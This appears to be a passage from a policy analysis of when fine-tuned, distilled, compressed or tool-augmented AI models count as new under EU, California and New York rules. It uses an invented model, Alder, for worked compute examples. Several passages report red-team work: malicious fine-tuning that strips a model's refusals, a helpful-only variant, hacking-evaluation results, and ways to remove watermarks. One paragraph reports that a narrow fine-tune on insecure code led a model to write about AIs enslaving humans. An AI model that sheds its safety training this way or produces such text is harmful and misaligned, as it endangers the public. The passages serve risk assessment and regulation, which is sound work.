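Suppose also that the update mainly makes Alder better at translating novels, while the agent product can break into well-defended networks that Alder could not breach on its own. Whether a model is "substantially modified" could plausibly depend on how much training compute was added, or on whether the change materially increases catastrophic risk. For the first reading, the table uses the 15% cutoff that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for deciding when fine-tuning should count toward a compute threshold. The last row applies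 the definition from California's training-data law.

| Test | Is the update substantial? | Is the agent product substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute has grown by more than 15% | Yes, by 40% | No, by nothing |
| Catastrophic risk has materially increased | No | Yes |
| Functionality or performance has materially changed | Yes | Yes |

The compute and risk readings lead to opposite conclusions about each release. A developer that chose the compute reading would report on the release that is better at translation but not on the one that is better at hacking.

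The risk reading fits the law's purpose, because the law is mainly about catastrophic risk and so is the most informative part of the report. But the developer could use the law's text to argue for leaving out the agent product. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Since this list separates modification from combination, adding tools to unchanged weights could count as combination rather than modification. However, the law also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, which describes the whole agent product at least as well as it describes a set of weights.

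A broad reading would create little extra work for developers, because the report can be a few pages added to an existing system card and the law doesn't require new tests. The case for exempting the translator would be stronger if the phrase still triggered "additional assessments", as it did in July 2025.

### A complaint about a different phrase

In an early public dispute under SB 53, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disagreed and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had published a safety report, so the dispute was about what its own framework required, not whether the model was new or modified enough to need a report.

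The same kind of argument could easily arise over an update, because a company with an ambiguous test for substantial modification can say after a release that the test meant something narrower than critics had assumed. SB 53 protects reasonable, good-faith statements about compliance, but it has no matching exception for failing to publish a report or failing to follow the company's own framework. A company that sincerely misread its own test could therefore still be penalized.

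The public may not learn of such a dispute while it is under way. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that they existed. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents are legally protected from retaliation if they report suspected violations to the Attorney General. The office must start publishing yearly summaries of those reports by January 1, 2027, but the summaries must be anonymized and aggregated, so they may not identify the company or model involved.

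## When does another company's fine-tune become a new model?

Many companies further train somebody else's model, for example to make it better at writing code. The European Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier. Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. This test applies only to outside companies, since a developer's own updates never create a new model.

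### The one-third line

According to the Act's preamble, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission based its answer on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission expects a change above the one-third threshold to alter a model significantly and to involve enough new data to matter for copyright.

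Training the invented model Alder took 7.5×10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.5×10^25 FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, that allows about 21 trillion tokens of further training. The outside company's fine-tune used 10^22 FLOP, which is about 8 billion tokens and 0.013% of Alder's training compute, so the company would not be a provider. An outside company would be a provider if it repeated the developer's own 3×10^25 FLOP update, which is above the threshold.

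The Commission chose a relative line because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. But this lets outsiders add the most compute to the largest models. A company could add 2.4×10^25 FLOP to Alder without crossing the line, while a company that trained a model from scratch with half that compute would face the presumption of systemic risk. The AI Office's April 2025 draft proposed a fixed line of about 3×10^24 FLOP for changes to models with systemic risk, roughly an eighth of Alder's line under the final rule.

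A modifier that passes the threshold with a general-purpose model without systemic risk must document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. It may struggle to carry them out. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifiers often lack the access or information needed to find and reduce the risks of their changes.

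### When the original figure is secret

Developers rarely publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25)
- about 3.3×10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23)

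Three changes to Alder show the difference this makes.

| Compute an outsider adds to Alder | Share of Alder's compute | Alder's compute is known (line: 2.5×10^25) | Alder's compute is unknown (line: 3.3×10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.013% | Below | Below |
| 5×10^24 FLOP | 6.7% | Below | Above |
| 3×10^25 FLOP | 40% | Above | Above |

The middle company's duties depend on whether Alder's developer discloses the model's training compute. For a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the fallback threshold is always lower than the one based on actual compute, so a modifier gains nothing by pretending not to know the figure and has a reason to ask the developer or make its own estimate.

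The fallback is strictest for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model took 9×10^24 FLOP to train, the actual cutoff is 3×10^24, but a modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute must apply a cutoff of 3.3×10^22, about 90 times lower. The modifier would still have only the lighter duties, as long as the modified model did not itself have systemic risk.

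### Is compute the whole test?

The guidelines treat compute only as an indicator of a significant change, so a small fine-tune that greatly increased a model's hacking ability could make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, by contrast, says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who relied on the FAQ would probably feel safe below that threshold, but neither document is binding. According to CADE, a later Commission FAQ links the modifier's duties to both the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system.

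When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer may keep the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so it could treat some customers' fine-tunes as the developer's own modifications.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests that a company may become the provider if it sells a modified model under its own name or trademark, even if the modification is below the one-third threshold. The idea comes from general EU product guidance. If the Commission applied it strictly, a large share of published fine-tunes would give the companies behind them a provider's duties, which is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's reference to "exceptional circumstances".

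### A change nine times over the line

When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to use more than a third of the original model's compute. Within a year, the coding company Cursor released one that did. Its Composer 2 model started from Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times the original compute, which is nine times the Commission's threshold and far enough above it that small differences in how compute is counted would not change the result.

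Cursor therefore appears to be the provider of a new model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU. It could argue that Composer 2 isn't general-purpose because it specializes in coding, but Composer 2 was built on a general-purpose model. If Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train, Composer 2's total training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would presume systemic risk. The AI Office does not appear to have said publicly how it classifies Composer 2.

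### Several changes in a row

Suppose three companies train Alder in turn, each adding 2×10^25 FLOP to the previous company's version. Each stays below the threshold of 2.5×10^25 FLOP, but together they add 80% of Alder's original compute. The guidelines don't specify whether the third company's "original model" is Alder or the second company's version. If it is the second company's version, the threshold rises with each round of training, and three companies that each stayed just below it could bring the total to almost 2.4 times Alder's original compute without any of them becoming a provider.

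The guidelines also don't cover a company that modifies a model in several stages. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total of the compute they use, because the Commission emphasizes cumulative compute elsewhere. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting one large training run into smaller ones.

The AI Office's draft would have presumed a modifier to be the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original model was below 10^25 FLOP and the modifier's training took the total above that figure, however small the modifier's share. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model for systemic risk. The final guidelines omit this test for modifiers. A company that adds 2×10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9×10^24 brings the total to 1.1×10^25, but the added compute is only 22% of the original model's. The same can happen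 with any original model between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still find that the change was significant, or designate the model as having systemic risk.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification that falls below the threshold for a new model. The law firm Orrick infers that the original developer is, even though the AI Act does not require modifiers to tell it anything. Orrick recommends contracts that oblige customers to report their modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. Such contracts can work for a model sold to known customers, but a developer that publishes its weights may never learn who has changed them. If it restricts modification in the license of an ordinary open model, it could lose the Act's exemptions for open-source releases.

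### California's fixed line

California's vetoed SB 1047 set fixed thresholds instead. A fine-tune of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, as Pistillo and Villalobos describe. The bill put unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tunes that used less compute in a separate category called "covered model derivatives."

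California's compute line would have been lower than Europe's for every model the bill covered. Europe's line is a third of the original model's training compute. Covered models started above 10^26 operations, so a third of their compute was always more than California's line of 3×10^25. For example, if the original model was trained with 1.5×10^26 operations, the European line is 5×10^25. An outside fine-tune of that model using 4×10^25 operations would have counted as a new covered model in California but falls below the European line.

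At first, the cost condition would seldom have changed whether a fine-tune counted as a new model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, so a fine-tune large enough to meet the compute condition would have cost about $30 million. If compute prices had fallen by more than two-thirds, some fine-tunes would have met the compute condition but cost too little to count as new models.

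### How much can a small fine-tune change?

A high threshold makes sense only if smaller changes rarely matter. In April 2025, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. That August, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported a direct test of how much a model's dangerous abilities could increase with further training. The researchers, from OpenAI, took a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company was preparing to publish. They trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, imitating a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

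For cybersecurity, the team used 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions, which a legitimate security company might also use. The trained model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither version nor OpenAI's o3 succeeded without hints. The team also tried other methods, such as training on successful solutions and choosing among several attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. Many of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking and happened because the model managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches.

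The biology results changed more. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Most of the improvement came from better browsing and from the model no longer refusing. Further training can remove refusals with little effect on the model's abilities.

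These results suggest that a fine-tune adds little ability when the original developer has already done similar training. Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain in cybersecurity this way, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on general agentic work. A model without such training may gain much more. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three older families of models whose fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original training compute, and conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks.

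With far more compute, another company can fine-tune a model to be among the best at a specialized task. Composer 2.5, which Cursor also built from Kimi K2.5, ranked third on a coding-agent index, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. This supports the Commission's view that very large modifications deserve separate treatment, but it doesn't show that the threshold should be a third of the original model's training compute.

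Compute is a worse guide to changes in safety behavior, so one can't infer from a small compute figure that a modified model still behaves safely. Williams and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training without the users intending it. The fine-tuner may not notice, because the model still does the job it was fine-tuned for. Wallace and colleagues studied deliberate misuse, so their results are weak evidence of how often fine-tuning weakens safety training in ordinary business use.

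### Who benefits from a high line?

The Commission defends the one-third threshold mainly as protecting innovation. In its FAQ, it says that "the vast majority of developers" can build on existing models without an excessive burden. It doesn't single out small firms, but duties designed for large developers would burden them most. The number of modified models is also a practical reason to limit which ones count as new. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training.

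Pistillo and Villalobos argue that a lower cutoff would also spare small firms. They proposed 15% for the American compute threshold, but the same reasoning applies to the European one. For Alder, 15% is about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, or roughly $11 million at their price estimate, while the European cutoff of a third comes to about $25 million. Few small companies could afford either, so protecting them doesn't explain why the cutoff is a third rather than 15%.

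Even the high threshold can affect small firms that modify the smallest general-purpose models, since a third of 10^23 FLOP costs about $33,000 at the same price. The limit on their duties protects these firms, because they have to document only their own changes.

However, a 15% line would miss most of the same risks. If ordinary fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, a change that weakens a model's safety training will usually fall below both lines. Williams and colleagues would instead place most of the responsibility on the original developer, who might have to add safeguards or restrict certain modifications. They would also offer voluntary guidance to developers and modifiers, and place direct duties only on modifiers who could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. These modifiers might, for example, have to test their versions for new dangerous capabilities.

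This approach fits the evidence better than a single compute threshold, but it has drawbacks. An original developer can't predict every modification, and if it is liable for all of them, it may forbid harmless ones. Regulators would also need a way to identify the few modifiers who should have direct duties, and they couldn't do that using compute alone.

### Testing likely changes before release

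Before publishing a model's weights, the original developer can also test the changes that outsiders are likely to make. OpenAI did this through the experiments by Wallace and colleagues. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company says that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the company's "High" danger level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High", even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's advanced training tools. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. These findings contributed to OpenAI's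 decision to publish the weights.

With this approach, nobody has to decide which of thousands of later fine-tunes is a new model. The developer also does the testing while it can still withhold the weights. But the result holds only for the kinds of modification the testers tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, and that further pre-training might have made the model more capable. Better methods may also appear after release, when the developer can no longer recall the model.

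If developers compare each model only with the open models already available, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even though each is only slightly more dangerous than those before it. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

Tests like these would also make the European rule more coherent. The Commission assumes that the original developer can't foresee the effects of changes above the one-third threshold. A developer responsible for all changes below that threshold should have some idea of what they could do. For Alder, that would mean considering outside training costing up to about $25 million, well above what OpenAI's researchers assumed their attacker could spend.

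## Does a distilled model count as new?

A company can copy much of a model's ability without using its weights. In distillation, a developer prompts one model (the teacher) for outputs and trains another model (the student) on them (Toner 2026, testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee). The student has its own weights and usually costs little to train, so most current rules treat it as a minor model, regardless of what it learned from the teacher.

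### How a student learns

The common form of distillation has four steps:

1. The developer picks a student, either a fresh network or a small model that somebody has already pre-trained.
2. It sends the teacher many prompts, such as mathematics problems.
3. The teacher writes an answer to each, often with its reasoning, and the developer may throw out the bad ones.
4. The developer trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

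The developer never needs the teacher's weights, so this works even on a model that its owner only offers online.

Suppose the small model trained on output from the hypothetical Alder has 20 billion active parameters. Its 2×10^24 FLOP of training then covers about 17 trillion tokens, one trillion of which Alder generated. A rule based on origin would count the student as new, because its weights come from a different training run. A rule based on input would rank it far below its teacher. But the student might solve problems almost as well as Alder, in which case a rule based on capability would group them together.

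### What passes from teacher to student

DeepSeek released six small models that it had trained on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested these six and a seventh model that other researchers had trained on R1's outputs. Their method identified R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven. R1's outputs had clearly left a strong trace, but the method measures how well a student model predicts a teacher's text, not how well it reasons or whether it refuses dangerous requests.

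Their own training experiments are better evidence about ability. They distilled three teachers into four small base models, using two sets of prompts, to make 24 students. Distillation improved 19 of them, but the other five did worse than their base models. These students had only 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn more reliably. Still, a developer can't assume that a student has its teacher's ability just because it trained on the teacher's answers.

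Student models also pick up unintended habits. OpenAI's o1 uses unusual typographic characters more often than most models, and all four student models that Rawat and colleagues trained on its answers showed a clear trace of this. Three of the nine comparison models showed a weaker trace, so the researchers treat it as a clue rather than proof.

There is less evidence on safety behavior. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, describes a related experiment in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*. A team he had helped spent about $25 fine-tuning an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model produced text about wanting to have dinner with Hitler and about AIs enslaving humans. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning and didn't test whether a teacher's bad behavior spreads, but it suggests that narrow training data can change a student's behavior broadly.

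The student may not learn Alder's good behavior either. If Alder's trillion tokens are mostly worked solutions, they contain few refusals, and the student could learn Alder's mathematics without learning to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Alder's safety results would therefore be a poor substitute for testing the student.

### Whose compute counts?

Writing a token takes only about two of the six operations per parameter that training does. For Alder's 200 billion active parameters, the trillion tokens cost:

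2 × (2×10^11) × 10^12 = 4×10^23 FLOP

The student's total is then 2×10^24 + 4×10^23 = 2.4×10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk. If Alder's own training counted too, the total would be about 7.7×10^25, nearly eight times the threshold.

The lower figure applies because, under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the compute used to generate non-public training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. Alder would have to generate 20 trillion tokens, including any that the developer discarded, before the student's training compute reached 10^25 FLOP.

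One good reason to exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total is that a hobbyist who trained a tiny model on a few thousand of Alder's answers would otherwise have a model classified as posing systemic risk. But counting none of it ignores why developers distill models. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, 10^24 FLOP in the EU, which would cover Alder's student but not the hobbyist's.

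The Commission treats compression and merging differently, because both reuse existing weights. A developer can compress a model by quantizing or pruning it. Pruning means removing the parts of the network that contribute least and usually retraining the rest a little. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. In each case below, the original developer makes the new version of Alder.

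| Method | What happens to Alder's weights | Compute counted toward 10^25 FLOP | Likely status in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a fresh network | Nothing | 2.4×10^24 | Probably a new model below the threshold |
| Quantization | The developer stores them less precisely | 7.5×10^25 | Still Alder |
| Pruning and retraining | The developer keeps some and trains them further | 7.5×10^25 plus the retraining | Still Alder |
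| Merging with a fine-tuned copy | The developer averages two sets | 7.5×10^25 plus the fine-tuning | Still Alder |

A developer could therefore have very different duties for a pruned Alder and a distilled student of the same size and ability. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would start the student from random weights or from someone else's small model. An outside company that quantized or pruned Alder would normally add far less than a third of Alder's compute, so it would not become the provider of a new model.

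California counts the computation used in both the original training run and later modifications, so a compressed copy of a frontier model would probably still be a frontier model there, though the law doesn't mention compression. A student model trained with new weights is hard to describe as a modification of its teacher, so its own training would have to exceed 10^26 operations for it to count as a frontier model.

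Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, warns that models with identical capabilities may face different rules for this reason. She wants Congress to direct a federal center to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That definition would treat a distilled model like any other, but someone would have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied.

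### New York's distillation clause

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

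Assembly Member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, told The Cognitive Revolution that the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". He was discussing an earlier draft with the same basic design. Bores wanted to cover both the leading companies and those that followed them cheaply, especially overseas. He conceded that the DeepSeek model then in the news would not have been covered, because he believed its teacher model, o1, had used less than 10^26 operations.

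Other students would have been exempt too. Alder is too small to be a frontier model under the act, so suppose again that every training run was twice as large. The student then uses 4×10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, which puts the student's training at about $4 million, below the limit. The act counted only the cost of the final training run, so it apparently left out the cost of generating Alder's answers. A student of a student would also have been exempt, because the teacher had to qualify as a frontier model through its own compute.

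AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, objected to obligations on companies that "build AI derived from frontier models". It warned that developers might restrict open releases and that startups would lose access to them. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, answered similar criticism by saying that the bill had no provisions about responsibility for "derivative models". The original developer was indeed not responsible for a student that somebody else made, but the clause did impose duties on the student's developer if that developer was large enough.

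Because of the $100 million condition, the RAISE Act seems to pose little direct threat to startups. The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many existing models would meet the distillation clause, and it estimated probably none, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. A reader of his post pointed out that without the $5 million limit, a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models might have come under the act because an intern distilled a large open model for a few hundred dollars.

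Governor Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her proposed rewrite left out the distillation clause. In Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, an unnamed source said, "They just let China off the hook." The amendments Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, removed the clause.

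The governor's complaint applies fairly well to the clause, since the act didn't specify how to measure "similar or equivalent" capabilities. New York probably lost little immediate coverage, because few models would have qualified. The loss could grow as developers spend more on distillation. Maldonado reports that Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same compute threshold as California. Distilled models may therefore go uncovered there too.

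### Small versions of a flagship

Developers often sell a smaller, cheaper version of their best model, and may use the best model to train it. The table gives the likelier European reading of such a student, because a fresh pre-training run normally starts a new model. The exemption for teacher compute would also matter much less if a developer's own students always inherited their teacher's status. However, the Commission named distillation among its reasons for defining a model's lifecycle broadly, so it could regard the student as a later stage of Alder, with all of Alder's safety duties.

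If the safety duties applied to the student, the developer could try to show that it was "similarly safe or safer" than Alder and skip some of the work they require. OpenAI's policy on its distilled models also starts from the company's earlier finding about the parent model. Both approaches at least compare the student with its teacher, which a compute threshold does not.

The gap is widest if the developer never releases the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" model that a company trains above the threshold and keeps to itself, while selling a student that falls below it. They would cover the student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, whether or not the teacher was released. This would work only if regulators could find out about unreleased models.

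### When a rival distills without permission

In early 2026, the leading American AI companies accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect outputs from its models, Toner reports. OpenAI made similar allegations in a February letter to lawmakers, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

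The American government has treated such campaigns mainly as a kind of theft. A White House memorandum called them "acts of malicious exploitation", and in April the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies, according to Just Security. Neither step requires anyone to test the resulting models or publish a safety report on them.

The student model's developer is the most obvious party to owe a report. If it offers the student in the EU, it is the model's provider and must work out whether the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That total includes the compute used to generate the copied answers, even though another company generated them. A developer copying a rival's model seldom knows the teacher's parameter count, so it would have to guess. It also has little reason to disclose that it used the answers. In California and New York, it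 would owe a report only if the student itself exceeded 10^26 operations.

The teacher's developer might also have had to report unauthorized distillation under the original RAISE Act, which counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if there was demonstrable evidence that the use had increased the risk of critical harm. A large developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state. The version the New York State Legislature passed in 2026 covers unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and several other kinds of incident, but not unauthorized use by itself. A rival that collects answers through thousands of accounts never obtains the weights, so the teacher's developer would usually have nothing to report.

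### Can a test show where a model came from?

If a company denies copying a model, investigators can look for signs of the original in the suspected copy's answers. Fine-tunes are easier to trace than distilled models because they keep most of the original's weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave pairs of models random prompts and compared the next token each produced. They concluded that one model derived from another if the two agreed significantly more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of all real links.

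Results like these depend heavily on the conditions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared 770 pairs of models, including fine-tunes, merges, quantized copies and distilled students. The researchers picked multiple-choice questions that the original model answered in unusual ways, often wrongly, and checked whether the suspected derivative gave the same answers. Their test found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older tests, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, found 7% to 19% at the same false-positive rate. When the researchers gave all the models plain prompts without chat formatting, the best of the older tests found 82%.

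Even a 1% false positive rate is high if few of the tested models are derived from the original. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, ten of which derive from Alder. At Stemma's rates, it would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about ten, so more than half of its accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on their scores alone.

Tests designed for distillation also often require a good idea of which model was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues compare how well a suspect model predicts each candidate teacher's answers with how well an earlier version of the suspect did. This works well for identifying the teacher when it is among the candidates, but deciding whether any distillation occurred is harder. When they set the cutoff using other students of the same teacher, they were right in 26 of 28 real-world cases. With teachers absent from the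 calibration data, accuracy fell to 61% in their controlled experiments.

Their method also failed completely on the R1 students when they hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. Many companies now hide or summarize their models' reasoning, so outsiders could rarely use this test on the teachers that rivals most want to copy. The teacher's owner has the full reasoning and could still run the test. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) report perfect detection with a different test that also relies on the teacher's reasoning, but they tried only one teacher and one type of student.

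The owner can make detection easier by watermarking the teacher's answers. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that, for each of four teachers, a detector identified 96% to 100% of the students trained on watermarked answers. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose the teacher's words so that a student picks up the watermark more strongly, with little loss in answer quality. Watermarks can't help with answers that a rival collected before the owner started watermarking, and Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can weaken or remove them.

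Even correctly identifying the teacher might not have been enough to show that New York's original clause covered the student. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after the student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers. A trace that appears so early shows that the student learned something from the teacher, but not that it gained similar capabilities or cost more than $5 million to train. The state would have needed capability tests and the developer's training records to establish those facts.

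## Can a model need new tests when its weights have not changed?

A developer can change what a model can do without training it further, by allowing more inference compute, connecting new tools, or letting more people use the model in more ways. These changes don't add to training compute, so they can't push a model over the thresholds in European and American law. The European code of practice and OpenAI's framework cover such changes only if the developer judges them important enough.

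### More inference compute

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use the same weights but run more computation in parallel on each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on a set of biochemistry tests, the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The new model added 1.35 points, and the Pro setting added another 6.94, about five times as much.

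This is only one test, and OpenAI describes it as correlated with biological risk rather than a direct measure of it. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate a jump of 30% between models. It calculates the jump by subtracting one score from the other, so even the Pro version's total gain of 8.29 points is far below the threshold. As a proportion of the old score, the same gain is 27%, close to the threshold. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80% and the Pro version scored slightly above it, at 81.67%.

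Extra attempts also help with hacking. Before GPT-5.5 was released, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave it expert-level hacking tasks. The model solved 66.7% of them with one attempt and 90.5% with five, though the margins of error were 13 to 16 points. Scores were still rising at the institute's limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on these tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, so the institute had not found the most the model could do.

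### New tools

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* describes tests of a product that searches the web and writes long reports. The testers gave the model more than 100 public hacking challenges, in which it had to find text hidden in a vulnerable system. They ran the tests with and without web browsing.

| Level of challenge | Solved within 12 attempts, no browsing | Solved within 12 attempts, browsing | Single-attempt success, browsing | The same, without attempts that found hints online |
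|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Browsing appeared to help the model greatly with the college-level hacking challenges, but in many attempts the model had found a published solution. Once OpenAI removed those attempts, the single-attempt results with and without browsing were within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not have made the model meaningfully better at hacking.

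That conclusion is reasonable for new problems. But the filter also discards attempts that might have succeeded without the hints, so it could hide some real benefit. An attacker facing a known, unfixed flaw can look up a published method too.

Browsing was more clearly useful in virology. OpenAI found that it improved performance on 350 troubleshooting questions whose answers were not online, because the model found relevant information. With browsing, a version of the model without the final safety training scored 62%, 21 points above GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is a different model, so the gap doesn't measure how much browsing contributed.

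### Wider access

A developer can widen access to a model by letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or raising a usage limit. The first two let other people alter copies of the weights, though the original weights stay the same.

The closest measurement compares two versions of GPT-5's reasoning model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the version OpenAI planned to release and a "helpful-only" variant with different post-training, meant to answer requests the release version would refuse. According to OpenAI, the release version refused every prompt in SecureBio's agentic and long-form tests, while the variant scored 0.975 on one agentic task and 0.825 on a long virology task.

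The variant was more willing to help, but not clearly more knowledgeable. On SecureBio's shorter question sets, where refusals were rare, it often did slightly worse than the release version. On one set about human pathogens, it scored 42.9% and the release version scored 53.7%. The comparison suggests what an outsider could gain by training away a model's refusals, but doesn't measure how easy that would be.

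Raising a model's usage limits can also create a need for new tests. OpenAI judged Deep Research poorly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, needed a lot of computation and had low usage limits. At launch, Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could make 100 requests a month. Willison (2025) reported that three weeks later they had 120, and subscribers to the $20 Plus plan had 10. These limits are still low, but a hundredfold increase would remove part of OpenAI's argument without any change to the model. OpenAI did not measure how the risk would grow with the limit. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so it no longer has a reason under that framework to check.

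### Alder's agent product under the rules

The invented agent product uses Alder's original weights with new tools, 20 times the inference compute and a new name. Its training compute is still 7.5×10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference compute into training compute. They treat 100 to 1,000 times more inference as equivalent to 100 times more training. If that rate also holds for smaller increases, 20 times more inference is equivalent to between 7 and 20 times more training. If lawmakers adopted the proposal, Alder would then count as at least 5.5×10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold.

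The European code applies to models, not to the systems built around them. But Samwald and colleagues write that a risk assessment should include the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. The code also lists new tools and more inference compute as examples of material changes. If the agent product could do something that Alder's model report had ruled out, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, the developer would have to complete a full assessment before selling it.

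The agent product would probably fall under OpenAI's framework both as a significant new feature and as an agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, so it would need automated tests before release.

The extra compute alone could be enough to matter. GPT-5.5 completed one of the UK institute's simulated attacks on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that an expert would need 20 hours. If Alder had the same success rate and the agent product used its extra compute for 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be:

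1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

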